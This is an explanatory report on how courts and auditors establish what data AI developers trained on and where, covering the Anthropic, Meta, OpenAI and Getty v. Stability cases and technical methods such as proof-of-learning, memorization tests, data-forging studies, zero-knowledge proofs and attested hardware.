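Anthropic's engineers then chose subsets of the library for each "data mix", tested the results and changed their selections. They made a working copy of each chosen book, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and repeated headers, and then a tokenised copy. At the cleaning stage they could also remove duplicates. If a program kept one of four copies of *The Lost Night*, the text in the training set would look much the same whichever copy it kept. Yet the source mattered legally, because Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to keep its scans of purchased books but not its pirated library. An investigator might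 be able to identify the copy from scanning errors or from a hash recorded before cleaning.

An examiner needs the data loader's code as well as the file list, because the chance that a run missed a book when it stopped early depends on how the loader shuffled the text. Suppose the novel comes to 120,000 tokens and the loader cuts text into sequences of 8,192 tokens, which makes 15 pieces. Suppose also that the run stopped after reading 60% of the books. If the loader shuffled all the pieces separately, the chance that the run missed every piece of this novel is 0.4 to the power of 15, or about one in a million. If it shuffled whole books, the chance is 40%. The last step is to match the run to a checkpoint, and the checkpoint to a product that people can use.

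In the lawsuits so far, claimants have usually been able to show that a company held their books, but not which models it trained on them.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that he relied entirely on documents and company admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. According to the documents, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept them and planned to "store everything forever". This showed that the library had a purpose beyond training, which decided the ruling on the library.

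The records about training were thinner. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixes, but took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when the judge ruled. Because Anthropic had asked for a ruling before trial, it had to prove its defence, and the judge held all gaps in the record against it. If the authors had been the ones who had to prove training, the missing spreadsheet would have hurt them instead.

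Judges have made Meta and OpenAI hand over many documents, even though both companies resisted disclosure at many points. Ertan and colleagues expect future disputes to need technical evidence because developers will be less forthcoming. That may be true of developers that are beyond a court's reach or that kept no records.

The parties settled, and a new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic is to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that claims covered 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the agreement covers only Anthropic's acquisition and copying of those works up to 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over a model's outputs, later conduct, or books not on the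 list. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them, except any it is legally required to preserve.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying "after using pirated copies of their works to train its Claude chatbot". Judge Alsup had also written of training "Claude and its precursors". But Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by the authors' lawyers, reports that Anthropic certified in the agreement that it had not used LibGen or PiLiMi material in any commercial model. Both accounts can be true if, as Anthropic later said in the Meta cases, those files went only into early research models. The certification, as the lawyers describe it, names those two libraries and does not mention Books3. No trial tested the certification, so the settlement, the largest in this field, is much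 better evidence of what Anthropic held than of what it trained Claude on.

### Demands in the music and Meta cases

Song lyrics are harder to trace than novels, because a catalogue lists books by title and a song may be quoted inside a memoir. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic over lyrics. On 8 September 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered the company to give them the raw text, extracted text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The publishers can use the metadata to look for songbooks and then search the text of the other books for lyrics.

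A match would prove that Anthropic held the lyrics. The extracted text might prove slightly more, since somebody had to run a program to produce it from the book files. Engineers do this before training, but they also do it to make a library searchable, and Anthropic had built search tools for its library. The judge also ordered Anthropic to answer one written question under oath and hand over the unredacted briefs from *Bartz*, so the publishers could start from what the authors in that case had already found. She postponed their request for all documents about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent until the district judge decided whether torrenting claims could be added to the case.

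In the Meta cases, the claimants already had many documents and wanted the names of the people responsible for them. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) summarizes an order that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson issued on 19 October 2026 in *Kadrey* and four related suits. Meta must name everyone who made or approved a decision to obtain a pirate library containing the works of one plaintiff, Entrepreneur Media. This includes whoever approved the LibGen download within FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and whoever approved resuming a download from Anna's Archive, another pirate library. Meta must also name those who approved the use of BitTorrent and those who decided whether to upload files to others. It cannot answer by attributing a decision to a group. The claimants can then question the people named, request their messages,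 and check the server logs against both.

Three other plaintiffs, including the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul, won an order that Meta explain what it did with works it downloaded but never used for training. To answer, Meta has to compare its list of downloads with its list of training data. If a work appears in the download logs but Meta lists it neither as training data nor as unused, the plaintiffs will know that the answer is incomplete.

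Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it deleted on or about 13 July 2023. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had sued on 7 July. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show who ordered the deletion or whether that person knew of the suit. The size of the data does not identify the books, or even show how many there were. Nine terabytes would hold about 4.5 million files averaging 2 megabytes, but only about 450,000 scans averaging 20 megabytes. A surviving file list or torrent log would be far more useful than the total size.

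### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

Judge Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen in 2018. OpenAI made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on both, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. The link between LibGen and these models is not in doubt, but the deletion affected the narrower question of which books the datasets contained.

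OpenAI later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors suing it, who say these versions are incomplete. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 put Books1 at 12 billion tokens and Books2 at 55 billion, so if the recovered files fall well short of those totals, some of the text is missing. The paper also reported that training covered only about 43% of Books2, so finding a book there would not prove that GPT-3 was trained on the whole book.

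OpenAI's explanation for deleting the datasets has changed. In letters in March and April 2024, its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them because it no longer used them. In January 2025, its witness testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision. That June, OpenAI tried to replace both letters with versions that omitted the reason, then said it had no reasons it could disclose without revealing legal advice.

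Magistrate Judge Wang decided in November 2025 that OpenAI had given up its right to keep its lawyers' messages secret. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she had examined a sample and found such messages "likely probative of willfulness". Judge Stein set her decision aside in February 2026. He reasoned that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, and that OpenAI had not given up its right to secrecy just by denying that it infringed copyright deliberately. In return, OpenAI may not argue at trial that it believed its conduct was lawful. The authors suing OpenAI may therefore never see the best evidence of why it deleted the data.

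In October 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the authors suing it most of the Slack messages and emails they wanted about training, the deletion and plans to collect more books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In a filing in the Southern District of New York, the authors allege that OpenAI's staff knew the datasets as "LibGen1" and "LibGen2". If so, a search for the public names alone could miss many relevant messages. Staff discussed the deletion in a Slack channel first named "excise-libgen" and later "project-clear", according to *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*.

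The authors add that these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted. This weakens the original explanation, since a company that routinely cleared out unused data would presumably have deleted others. But it doesn't show that OpenAI intended to destroy evidence, because a company might also delete pirated books just to stop holding them.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) argues that developers can be faulted whether they keep pirated books or delete them. Judge Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping such books after training, while Judge Wang thought that OpenAI's decision to delete them could count against it. A developer could partly avoid this problem by deleting the books but keeping a manifest of their titles and hashes, plus a dated note of who deleted them and why. An examiner could then still find out what the books were.

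### How omissions show

An examiner who suspects that a record is incomplete can compare it with others that engineers made for different purposes. The simplest check is to compare dates. If the job scheduler shows that a run began in May and the manifest lists files created in June, the manifest describes some other copy of the data. A two-month gap in a catalogue that otherwise gains entries every week is also worth asking about, although the person who maintained it may have been on leave.

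Hashes are more precise, but an examiner cannot tell from a hash alone why a file doesn't match the manifest. Saving a file in another format changes its hash even if every word stays the same, so careless developers will produce many innocent mismatches. The examiner should compare the contents before drawing conclusions.

Backups and version histories are particularly useful because people often forget about them. An old copy of the mixture settings may list a source that is missing from the current one. Messages can also reveal missing sources. If an engineer wrote that adding a "books v2" folder had improved the model, and the produced records contain no such folder, the examiner knows to ask for it. Personal notes can also help. Bloomberg Law reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal.

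Token totals provide a check on the whole dataset. In the following invented example, a developer lists everything it says it used to pretrain a model. The number of passes is how many times the model was trained on each source.

| Source | Tokens in source (billions) | Passes | Tokens read (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Computer code | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Scientific papers | 80 | 2 | 160 |
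| Licensed books | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| **Total** | | | **1,720** |

The experiment log shows 500,000 training steps of 4 million tokens each, or 2,000 billion tokens in total. That is 280 billion more than the 1,720 billion on the developer's list. The examiner first looks for innocent explanations. The log shows that the run crashed several times, went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated a total of 15,000 steps. Those repeats account for 60 billion tokens, so the final model's training comes to 1,940 billion. The developer also counted its sources with an older tokeniser. Recounting a sample with the right one gives 5% more tokens, which raises the listed total to 1,806 billion.

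That leaves 134 billion tokens without a source. At 120,000 tokens per book, they could be 1.1 million books read once, or about 370,000 read three times. They could also be unsaved examples that another model generated during the run. The gap shows that the list is incomplete but not what is missing. To identify the missing data, the examiner would check the data-loader state, which may name the source, and old storage listings, which may show a folder of about the right size.

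This check is much too coarse to find a single book. If the recount is accurate only to within 1%, the uncertainty is about 18 billion tokens, or some 150,000 books. The check would also miss a substitution. If a developer replaced a pirated collection in its list with the same amount of licensed text, the total would still be correct.

### What a false record would defeat

A false record that is complete and consistent would pass all of these checks, because they compare the record only with itself. Its dates would be in order, its token totals would add up, and its hashes would match because someone had calculated them from the substituted files. A developer that had altered everything on its systems could mislead even an expert with unlimited access to them.

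A forged record would be difficult to produce because it would have to agree with the backups, years of messages and the memories of people who may have left the company. The disputes with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI concern withheld, unsearched and deleted material rather than forged logs. Comparing internal records works well when a developer is careless or hopes nobody will look closely. If the developer is willing to forge records, the examiner needs evidence that the developer could not rewrite, such as a hash lodged before the dispute or a compute provider's bills. The examiner can also re-run part of the training to check whether the supposed data produces the model's weights.

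## Checking that a training record is true

Training is a calculation, so an auditor can check the records by repeating part of the training. If the records are true, the auditor should arrive at the weights that the developer saved. Faking the arithmetic that links one checkpoint to the next is much harder for a developer than rewriting a log. To run the check, the auditor needs a training transcript, meaning the data, data order, code, settings and checkpoints said to have produced the model.

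### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first widely discussed check of this kind. It was meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to let a model's owner check work done by hired computers. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the settings, which items went into each batch, and a hash of those items. The developer then encrypts and signs the record and has it timestamped. If someone challenges the record, the developer must produce items that match the hashes. Until then, the data can stay private.

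The auditor first checks the starting weights. These are usually random numbers, and a statistical test can show whether they fit the distribution the developer says it used. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own record. Otherwise someone could take a finished model, train it slightly further and present it as new. The auditor then repeats the training between selected checkpoints and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. The two rarely match exactly because of small rounding differences, so the auditor has to accept some distance.

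Re-running all of the training would take as much computation as the original run. Jia and colleagues therefore re-ran only the parts that changed the weights most, where they expected false entries to show up.

Several of the method's inventors helped write *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which showed that a false record can pass if its errors stay within the tolerance or if the selection rule misses the false parts. Some earlier fakes failed when the auditor compared checkpoints that were closer together, which allows a tighter tolerance. But Fang and colleagues produced fakes that worked across different settings and took much less computation than training. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust check of this kind without a better theory of how training behaves.

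Proof-of-learning is also poorly suited to most legal disputes. It aims to make faking a training record more expensive than honest training, which would deter a thief who wants a model cheaply. But a developer facing a $1.5 billion copyright settlement might willingly pay for a second training run.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. The check should hold against any developer with a feasible amount of computing power, however much it is willing to spend. A transcript has to be faithful, meaning that the checkpoints really came from training on the listed data, and unique, meaning that the developer could not find a different dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training. Choi and colleagues offer several tests that together make a false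 transcript hard to produce, but do not prove it impossible.

The most reliable test is still to re-run a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. The auditor loads the first checkpoint, trains on the listed data in the listed order, and calculates the reproduction error:

reproduction error = distance between the re-run and reported end weights ÷ average distance that the two runs moved from the starting checkpoint

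Suppose the reported weights moved 9.8 units during the segment, the weights in the re-run moved 10.2, and the two end points are 0.5 apart. The reproduction error is 0.5 divided by the average distance moved, 10, or 5%. Dividing by the distance moved makes segments comparable, since weights change a lot early in training and less later. A segment passes if the error stays below a set tolerance in nearly all repetitions. To choose the tolerance, the auditor can re-run the same segment several times and measure how much the results vary. If they differ by only 1%, an error of 5% needs explaining.

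A close match is strong evidence that the record of that segment is true. But a careless developer can fail this test without lying, for example by recording the wrong software version or forgetting that an engineer changed a setting after a crash, so a mismatch shows only that something in the record is wrong, not what.

### The memorization test

Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that takes less and that an auditor could apply to every segment. They found that a language model temporarily memorizes the data it has just been trained on, so its loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) is lower on that data. They define a document's memorization at a given checkpoint as the average loss on held-out documents minus the loss on that document. The memorization delta is the change in this figure from one checkpoint to the next.

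In the following invented example, the transcript places a document between checkpoints 7 and 8.

| | Checkpoint 7 | Checkpoint 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on held-out documents | 3.40 | 3.38 |
| Loss on the document | 3.38 | 3.24 |
| Memorization | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The delta is 0.12. The model improved slightly on everything and much more on this document, as expected if the document was in the segment. One document is weak evidence, because its loss might have fallen for other reasons, but the auditor can sample many. If the listed order is false, each document should have about an even chance of a delta above the median for the whole training set. If 70 out of 100 sampled documents are above the median, the p-value is about 1 in 25,000.

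The same measurements give an upper bound on the share of listed data that the developer secretly left out. The auditor finds the cut-off below which 10% of held-out documents' deltas fall. Documents that the developer skipped should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below it. If the developer skipped half the segment, at least 5% of the listed documents should therefore be below the cut-off. The bound is:

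largest share left out = share of listed documents below the cut-off ÷ share of held-out documents below the cut-off

If the auditor finds 0.4% of the listed documents below the cut-off, the developer left out at most about 4%. If 3% are below it, the bound is 30%. A bound that high is a good reason to re-run the segment, but it does not mean that anything is missing, because some documents the model was trained on also have low deltas.

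### Fixing the seed and the data order

These tests would be less convincing if the developer could choose the starting weights or arrange the data to support a false record. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the data. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes, adds a number of its choice so it can run several experiments, and hashes the result. Publicly known programs then turn this seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The last documents in the order become the held-out set.

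Changing one comma in one document produces a different seed and an unrelated data order. If a developer later swapped a pirated novel for a licensed one, the new order would no longer match what the checkpoints had memorized. To hide the swap, the developer would have to find another dataset that happened to give nearly the same order, which Choi and colleagues expect to be computationally infeasible. Their argument about starting weights is less complete because it assumes that training from different random starts leads to final weights that are far apart, which is usual for large models but not guaranteed.

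### The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters (weights) on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18 segments. They also examined the 70-million, 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of public models whose developers had released the checkpoints and exact data order.

In both families, memorization of a segment was usually highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of commercial models. It weakened towards the end of training, when the program adjusts the weights less at each step. The last documents used to train the smallest Pythia model were hard to distinguish from others, but the effect was still visible in the 1-billion-parameter model.

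The researchers then simulated false transcripts. When they joined checkpoints from two different runs, the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. Checkpoints calculated as averages, without training, lacked the usual memorization pattern. The researchers also left 5%, 50% or 95% of the listed data out of training. The upper bound distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training in GPT-2, but it was too loose to be useful in the smallest Pythia model.

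Undeclared additions matter more in copyright and privacy cases, where people usually suspect the developer of using more data than it admits. The memorization test failed to detect them, because an auditor can't measure the loss on documents that nobody has listed. Choi and colleagues added computer code equal to 5% of one GPT-2 segment, or extra web text equal to 50% of it. The weights changed unusually much during that segment, and re-running it confirmed the discrepancy. But even the smaller addition was about 25 million tokens, as much text as 200 novels.

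The tests that don't re-run training segments use about 1.3% of the original training compute. The auditor samples 1% of the data and needs four sets of loss calculations, each using about a third of the compute needed to train on the same data, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. Re-running even one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 experiment would add 5.6%.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". The tests can also miss small direct changes to the weights, misreported settings that mask a larger change, and combinations of cheats that they would catch separately. The defence based on data order does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, because nobody knows that data in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning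 heavily in post-training, so this is a bigger gap than it was in 2023.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose an auditor re-runs segments picked at random, and re-running a false segment always exposes it. If 5% of the segments are false, the chance that 60 picks all miss them is 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This chance hardly depends on the size of the run, so random checks work well against a developer that has falsified much of its record.

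If only one segment in 10,000 is false, an auditor who re-runs 60 randomly chosen segments has a 0.6% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to re-run 9,500 segments, almost the entire training run. Random checks are therefore poor at finding a single book that was used once in training.

How the disputed data was spread through the run also matters. If a developer shuffled a pirated library evenly through the run and left it out of the record, the record is false for every segment, and re-running a single segment might reveal this. But the re-run can reveal it only if the library changed the weights by more than the tolerance. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, re-running detected an addition of about 3% to a segment. A collection of 200,000 novels would hold about 24 billion tokens, or 1.2% of a 2-trillion-token run, which is smaller than any addition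 Choi and colleagues tested.

An auditor can try to improve the odds by checking suspicious segments. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ranked training steps by unusual changes in the loss and the weights, then made most of their checks in the top 15% and chose the rest at random. In three test runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, they secretly altered five of 200 steps. When they quadrupled the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, the top 15% contained three of the five altered steps every time. The auditor then needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of picking at least one altered step, compared with 74 if all checks were random.

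When the researchers skipped updates instead, the top 15% of the ranking contained none of the five altered steps in two runs and one in the third. In those two runs, the auditor needed 92 checks, more than with purely random selection. Calculating these figures required knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. Since a developer who is hiding something also writes the log used for the ranking, an auditor should always choose a good share of the checks at random.

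### Forged transcripts

Some researchers feared a more fundamental attack on re-running, called data forging. Training on two different batches can change the weights by almost the same amount, so a developer might replace a batch containing a disputed work in the record with a batch that doesn't contain it, and attribute the small remaining difference to hardware noise. If this worked, the same weights could support two contradictory records, one with the disputed work and one without it.

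*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes two responses to this fear. Baluta and colleagues argued that an auditor with the original seed, software and hardware should accept no error, because the calculation should come out exactly the same, and proved that the known forging methods cannot achieve zero error. Suliman and colleagues agree that this test works under those conditions, but point out that auditors often lack the original hardware. They asked instead whether a forgery's errors could pass as ordinary noise.

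To find out, they trained four small models on tables, images and text, repeated the recorded steps ten times, and noted the largest difference. With standard 32-bit numbers, this noise never exceeded about one millionth. They then applied the known forging methods. With 32-bit numbers and one common 16-bit format, replacing every item in a batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the noise. With bfloat16, another 16-bit format widely used for large models, the errors were about 100 times larger. An auditor who has measured the noise carefully would notice errors of any of these sizes.

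The margin was much smaller when only one item in a batch of 100 differed and the model used bfloat16. Some of these errors were about the same size as the noise. This is the case that matters to a single author or photographer. However, a forger would have to succeed every time the item appeared in training, and the results varied greatly from step to step.

Setting the tolerance is also difficult. With settings that forced a fixed order of calculation, re-running on the same type of graphics processor (GPU) gave no error, but switching between two types gave errors of about one millionth. An auditor who had set the tolerance at one hundred-millionth, based on tests with one type, would have rejected an honest record from the other. A looser tolerance would avoid that mistake but leave more room for forgery.

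Suliman and colleagues also showed that, in theory, different batches can produce exactly the same change in the weights. But the batches they constructed contained values that no real image could have, and they know of no efficient way to find valid ones. These results suggest that forgery is difficult, but their largest model had only 5.7 million parameters, so the results may not hold for a large language model.

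### Removing the noise

The auditor needs a tolerance because re-running the training can give slightly different weights, due to rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 100 and 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different GPUs combine the parts in different orders, so their totals can differ.

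Xia and colleagues fixed the order for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same type of GPU and the same software. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pretrained an entire model so that others can repeat any step exactly on different hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order and rounds them by the same rules on every chip, and it calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position. It also keeps the data in the same order however many GPUs share the work. Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn, the company behind it, released the data,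 code and checkpoints, along with a tool for checking individual steps on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers.

If training can be repeated exactly, one undeclared document will change the result and cause the check to fail, provided someone checks the step that used it. Training took almost 28 days on 48 GPUs, so repeating all of it on one such GPU would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. A commercial developer would probably not allow this, because it would have to publish its data.

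### Locking the record in advance

Exact arithmetic shows that a record is correct. The developer can also show when the record existed by making a pre-commitment, which means lodging a hash of it with a trusted party before training. If the developer arranges the hashes of its documents in a tree, it can later reveal one document and prove that that document was on the list without showing the rest. In Xia and colleagues' tests, hashing and saving the records added less than 1% to each training step.

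A pre-commitment proves only that the developer had a particular list on a particular day. The developer might have trained on other or additional data, so the auditor still needs to re-run parts of the training. In Xia and colleagues' method, the developer seals the whole record before anyone draws the random steps to be checked, so the developer cannot correct only those steps. In one trial, the auditor picked ten steps from a 100-step run and rejected the record at a step where the logged change in the weights was zero but re-running gave about 0.085. The prototype does not prove that each batch came from the committed dataset, and a passed audit covers only the steps that the auditor repeated.

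*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a certificate produced during training. A program running alongside the training hashes each batch, takes a compact fingerprint of the weights after every step, and repeats a random 1% of the steps. The fingerprints must form a continuous chain, so a developer can't easily insert undeclared training between steps. Someone can later query the certificate to check whether a particular text was used. Because the check relies on matching hashes, it could miss a reworded copy.

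Training took at most 1.19 times as long for a model with 2 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma tested for random changes to the weights and for attempts to evade the fingerprint on a much smaller, 100-million-parameter model. They almost always detected undeclared data when it was spread evenly through the run and there was enough of it to alter a model's behaviour. This is weaker evidence that the method would detect a single undeclared novel. The fast version also depends on the developer being unable to alter or imitate the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and a court would need some evidence for it before relying on a certificate from a developer with a motive to cheat.

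### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a calculation is correct without showing them the data or weights. The developer commits to the data and the model, then proves that training on the data produced the model. Anyone can check the proof quickly without trusting the developer's hardware. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), *ZkAudit* also lets auditors ask questions about the committed data later. Without a way to ask such questions, a proof of training on a secret dataset would be of little use to an author who wants to know whether the dataset contains a particular book.

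Producing the proof is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system that proves each training step, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image recognition model. At that speed, proving the 80,957 training steps of Open-1B, a language model, would take more than two years, even if its steps were no harder to prove than VGG-11's. Liang and colleagues consider this direct approach impractical for large language models.

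Fine-tuning is easier to prove because it changes fewer weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) took 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step of LoRA training, and their final proof takes less than a fifth of a second to check. The proof links the added weights to a committed list of data sources and licences, but it doesn't cover the data used to pretrain the original model, where most disputed books and articles would be.

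Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving facts about the finished model instead of its training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what loss the model has on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The method works on models that already exist and could stop a developer from substituting another model during a test. But a low loss on a book is only statistical evidence that the model was trained on it, and must be interpreted as carefully as any other membership inference.

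### Attested hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and sign a statement identifying the software that was loaded, a process called attestation. An auditor can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), recent Nvidia systems extend this protection to GPUs and encrypt the connections between them, so even the data centre's operator cannot read or alter the data in use.

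Older systems protect only the main processor, which is too slow for large-scale training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculation and the protected processor repeats a random sample of it.

Attestation identifies the program, but not necessarily the data it read. To cover the data, the program must hash everything it reads and include the hashes in a signed record. Akgül and colleagues similarly argue that protected hardware alone is not enough to establish which data a developer used. The auditor must also trust the chips' manufacturer and physical security. It is unclear how large a model anyone has trained with its data attested from start to finish.

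### What works on a past run

Most current disputes are about models trained without any of these preparations. The table lists the methods an auditor can still use and the largest model on which researchers had demonstrated each by late 2026.

| Method | Works on an unprepared past run? | Largest demonstration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments with a tolerance | Yes, if the full transcript survives | 124 million parameters | Same share of training compute as the share re-run |
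| Memorization tests | Yes, if data and checkpoints survive | 1 billion | About 1.3% of training compute |
| Zero-knowledge proof about finished weights | Yes | 13 billion, main operations only | 131 seconds |
| Sealed records | No | 7 billion, LoRA only | Under 1% more time per step |
| Exact re-running on matching hardware | No | 14 billion, LoRA only | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion |
| Exact re-running on different hardware | No | 1.61 billion, full pretraining | Slower arithmetic |
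| Certificate made during training | No | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every training step | No | VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes per step |
| Attested hardware | No | Unclear | Needs suitable chips and software |

The largest commercial models are far bigger than any of these. The memorization effect became clearer as models grew, so it should help with them. But re-running even one segment could occupy thousands of GPUs. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run the segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so that the auditor could repeat a much shorter stretch.

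An auditor also needs more than the weights. Xia and colleagues explain that a usable checkpoint includes the state of the optimizer, which decides how far to move each weight based partly on earlier steps, as well as the state of the random number generator and the data loader's position. A preservation letter should list these items by name, because asking only for "model checkpoints" could leave the claimant with weights that nobody can use for an exact re-run.

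If only part of the transcript survives, the auditor may still be able to test that part. With two nearby checkpoints and the data used between them, the auditor could re-run that stretch of training with and without the disputed text and see which result is closer to the later checkpoint. This would work best over a few training steps, before noise builds up. If the developer has deleted the data, as OpenAI did with its book datasets, the auditor would need a complete recovered copy to repeat the training that used it.

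## Establishing where and when a model was trained

Re-running part of the training can confirm which data produced a model's weights, but not where the training took place, because the computation gives the same result in Virginia as in London. To establish where a run took place, and often when, an investigator needs evidence about the machines and the people who used them. Copyright law is national, so a claimant without that evidence can lose even when the developer admits using the claimant's work.

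### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, accepted that "at least some" images from the photo agency Getty Images' websites were used in training, according to the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). But the company denied that any of the training took place in the UK.

When Getty sued Stability in January 2023, it had no direct evidence of where the copying happened. Many of Stability's developers, including the lead developer for generative AI, lived and worked in the UK, so Getty asked the court to infer that someone had downloaded its pictures onto computers there.

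Stability asked the court to reject this claim without a trial. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023), a judgment of the High Court of England and Wales, sets out Stability's evidence. Much of it came from the company's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company that supplied its hardware. AWS customers choose a region for each service, which determines the data centres that provide it. A Stability witness checked the account's billing pages and reported that all the processing for Stable Diffusion had run in US regions. He acknowledged that the pages did not separate Stable Diffusion from the company's other work. He also said that the London office had ordinary laptops and no racks of GPUs.

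The same billing pages listed data transfers involving AWS's London region. The witness was "confident" that these had nothing to do with training, but had "yet to determine exactly what they relate to". The charge was small, but at two cents a gigabyte, a common AWS price between regions, $20 pays for a terabyte, enough for ten million 100-kilobyte pictures. Getty's expert, Professor Farid, also pointed out that the transfers could cover a large number of images.

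Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found other gaps. Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, was confident that no UK employee had worked on the model, but he had left his HR and legal teams to ask them and did not report the answers. He had also said in interviews that he had brought Ukrainian developers to the UK. A migration plan suggested that Stability had used other computers before it moved to AWS. Mostaque put the start date in late May 2022, less than three months before the model's release, but Farid would have expected at least nine months of development. Without a firm start date, the judge could not tell whether Stability's evidence about location covered the whole period.

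She therefore let the claim go to trial. Headdon and Hulstein (2024) report in *Getty Images UK claims against Stability AI to proceed to full trial* that she also said the same evidence, if given at trial, would provide "strong support" for Stability's position.

Getty never found the evidence it needed. *A win for AI developers?* (Stait, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) reports that disclosure, the English equivalent of discovery, did not materially improve Getty's case, and that the court refused to let Getty amend its claim two months before trial. Stability's witnesses then testified that nobody had downloaded training datasets onto UK computers or servers. Getty dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions.

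The inference from where staff worked was weak from the start because cloud computing lets people use machines in other countries. An engineer in London can start a training job in Virginia without any pictures passing through the UK. The location of staff is a good reason to ask for records, but it is weak evidence of where the copies were.

The November 2025 judgment left open where the training took place. Mrs Justice Smith recorded Getty's concession that it had no evidence of training in the UK, but wrote that she "need make no finding on the point" because Stability had not asked for one. Stability said training involved downloading each picture, storing it with Amazon, and copying it temporarily into GPU memory. Each copy could in principle be in a different country. CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026) reports that the final order dismissed the abandoned claim.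 Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* adds that the judge required the order to state that the court had not ruled on the claim.

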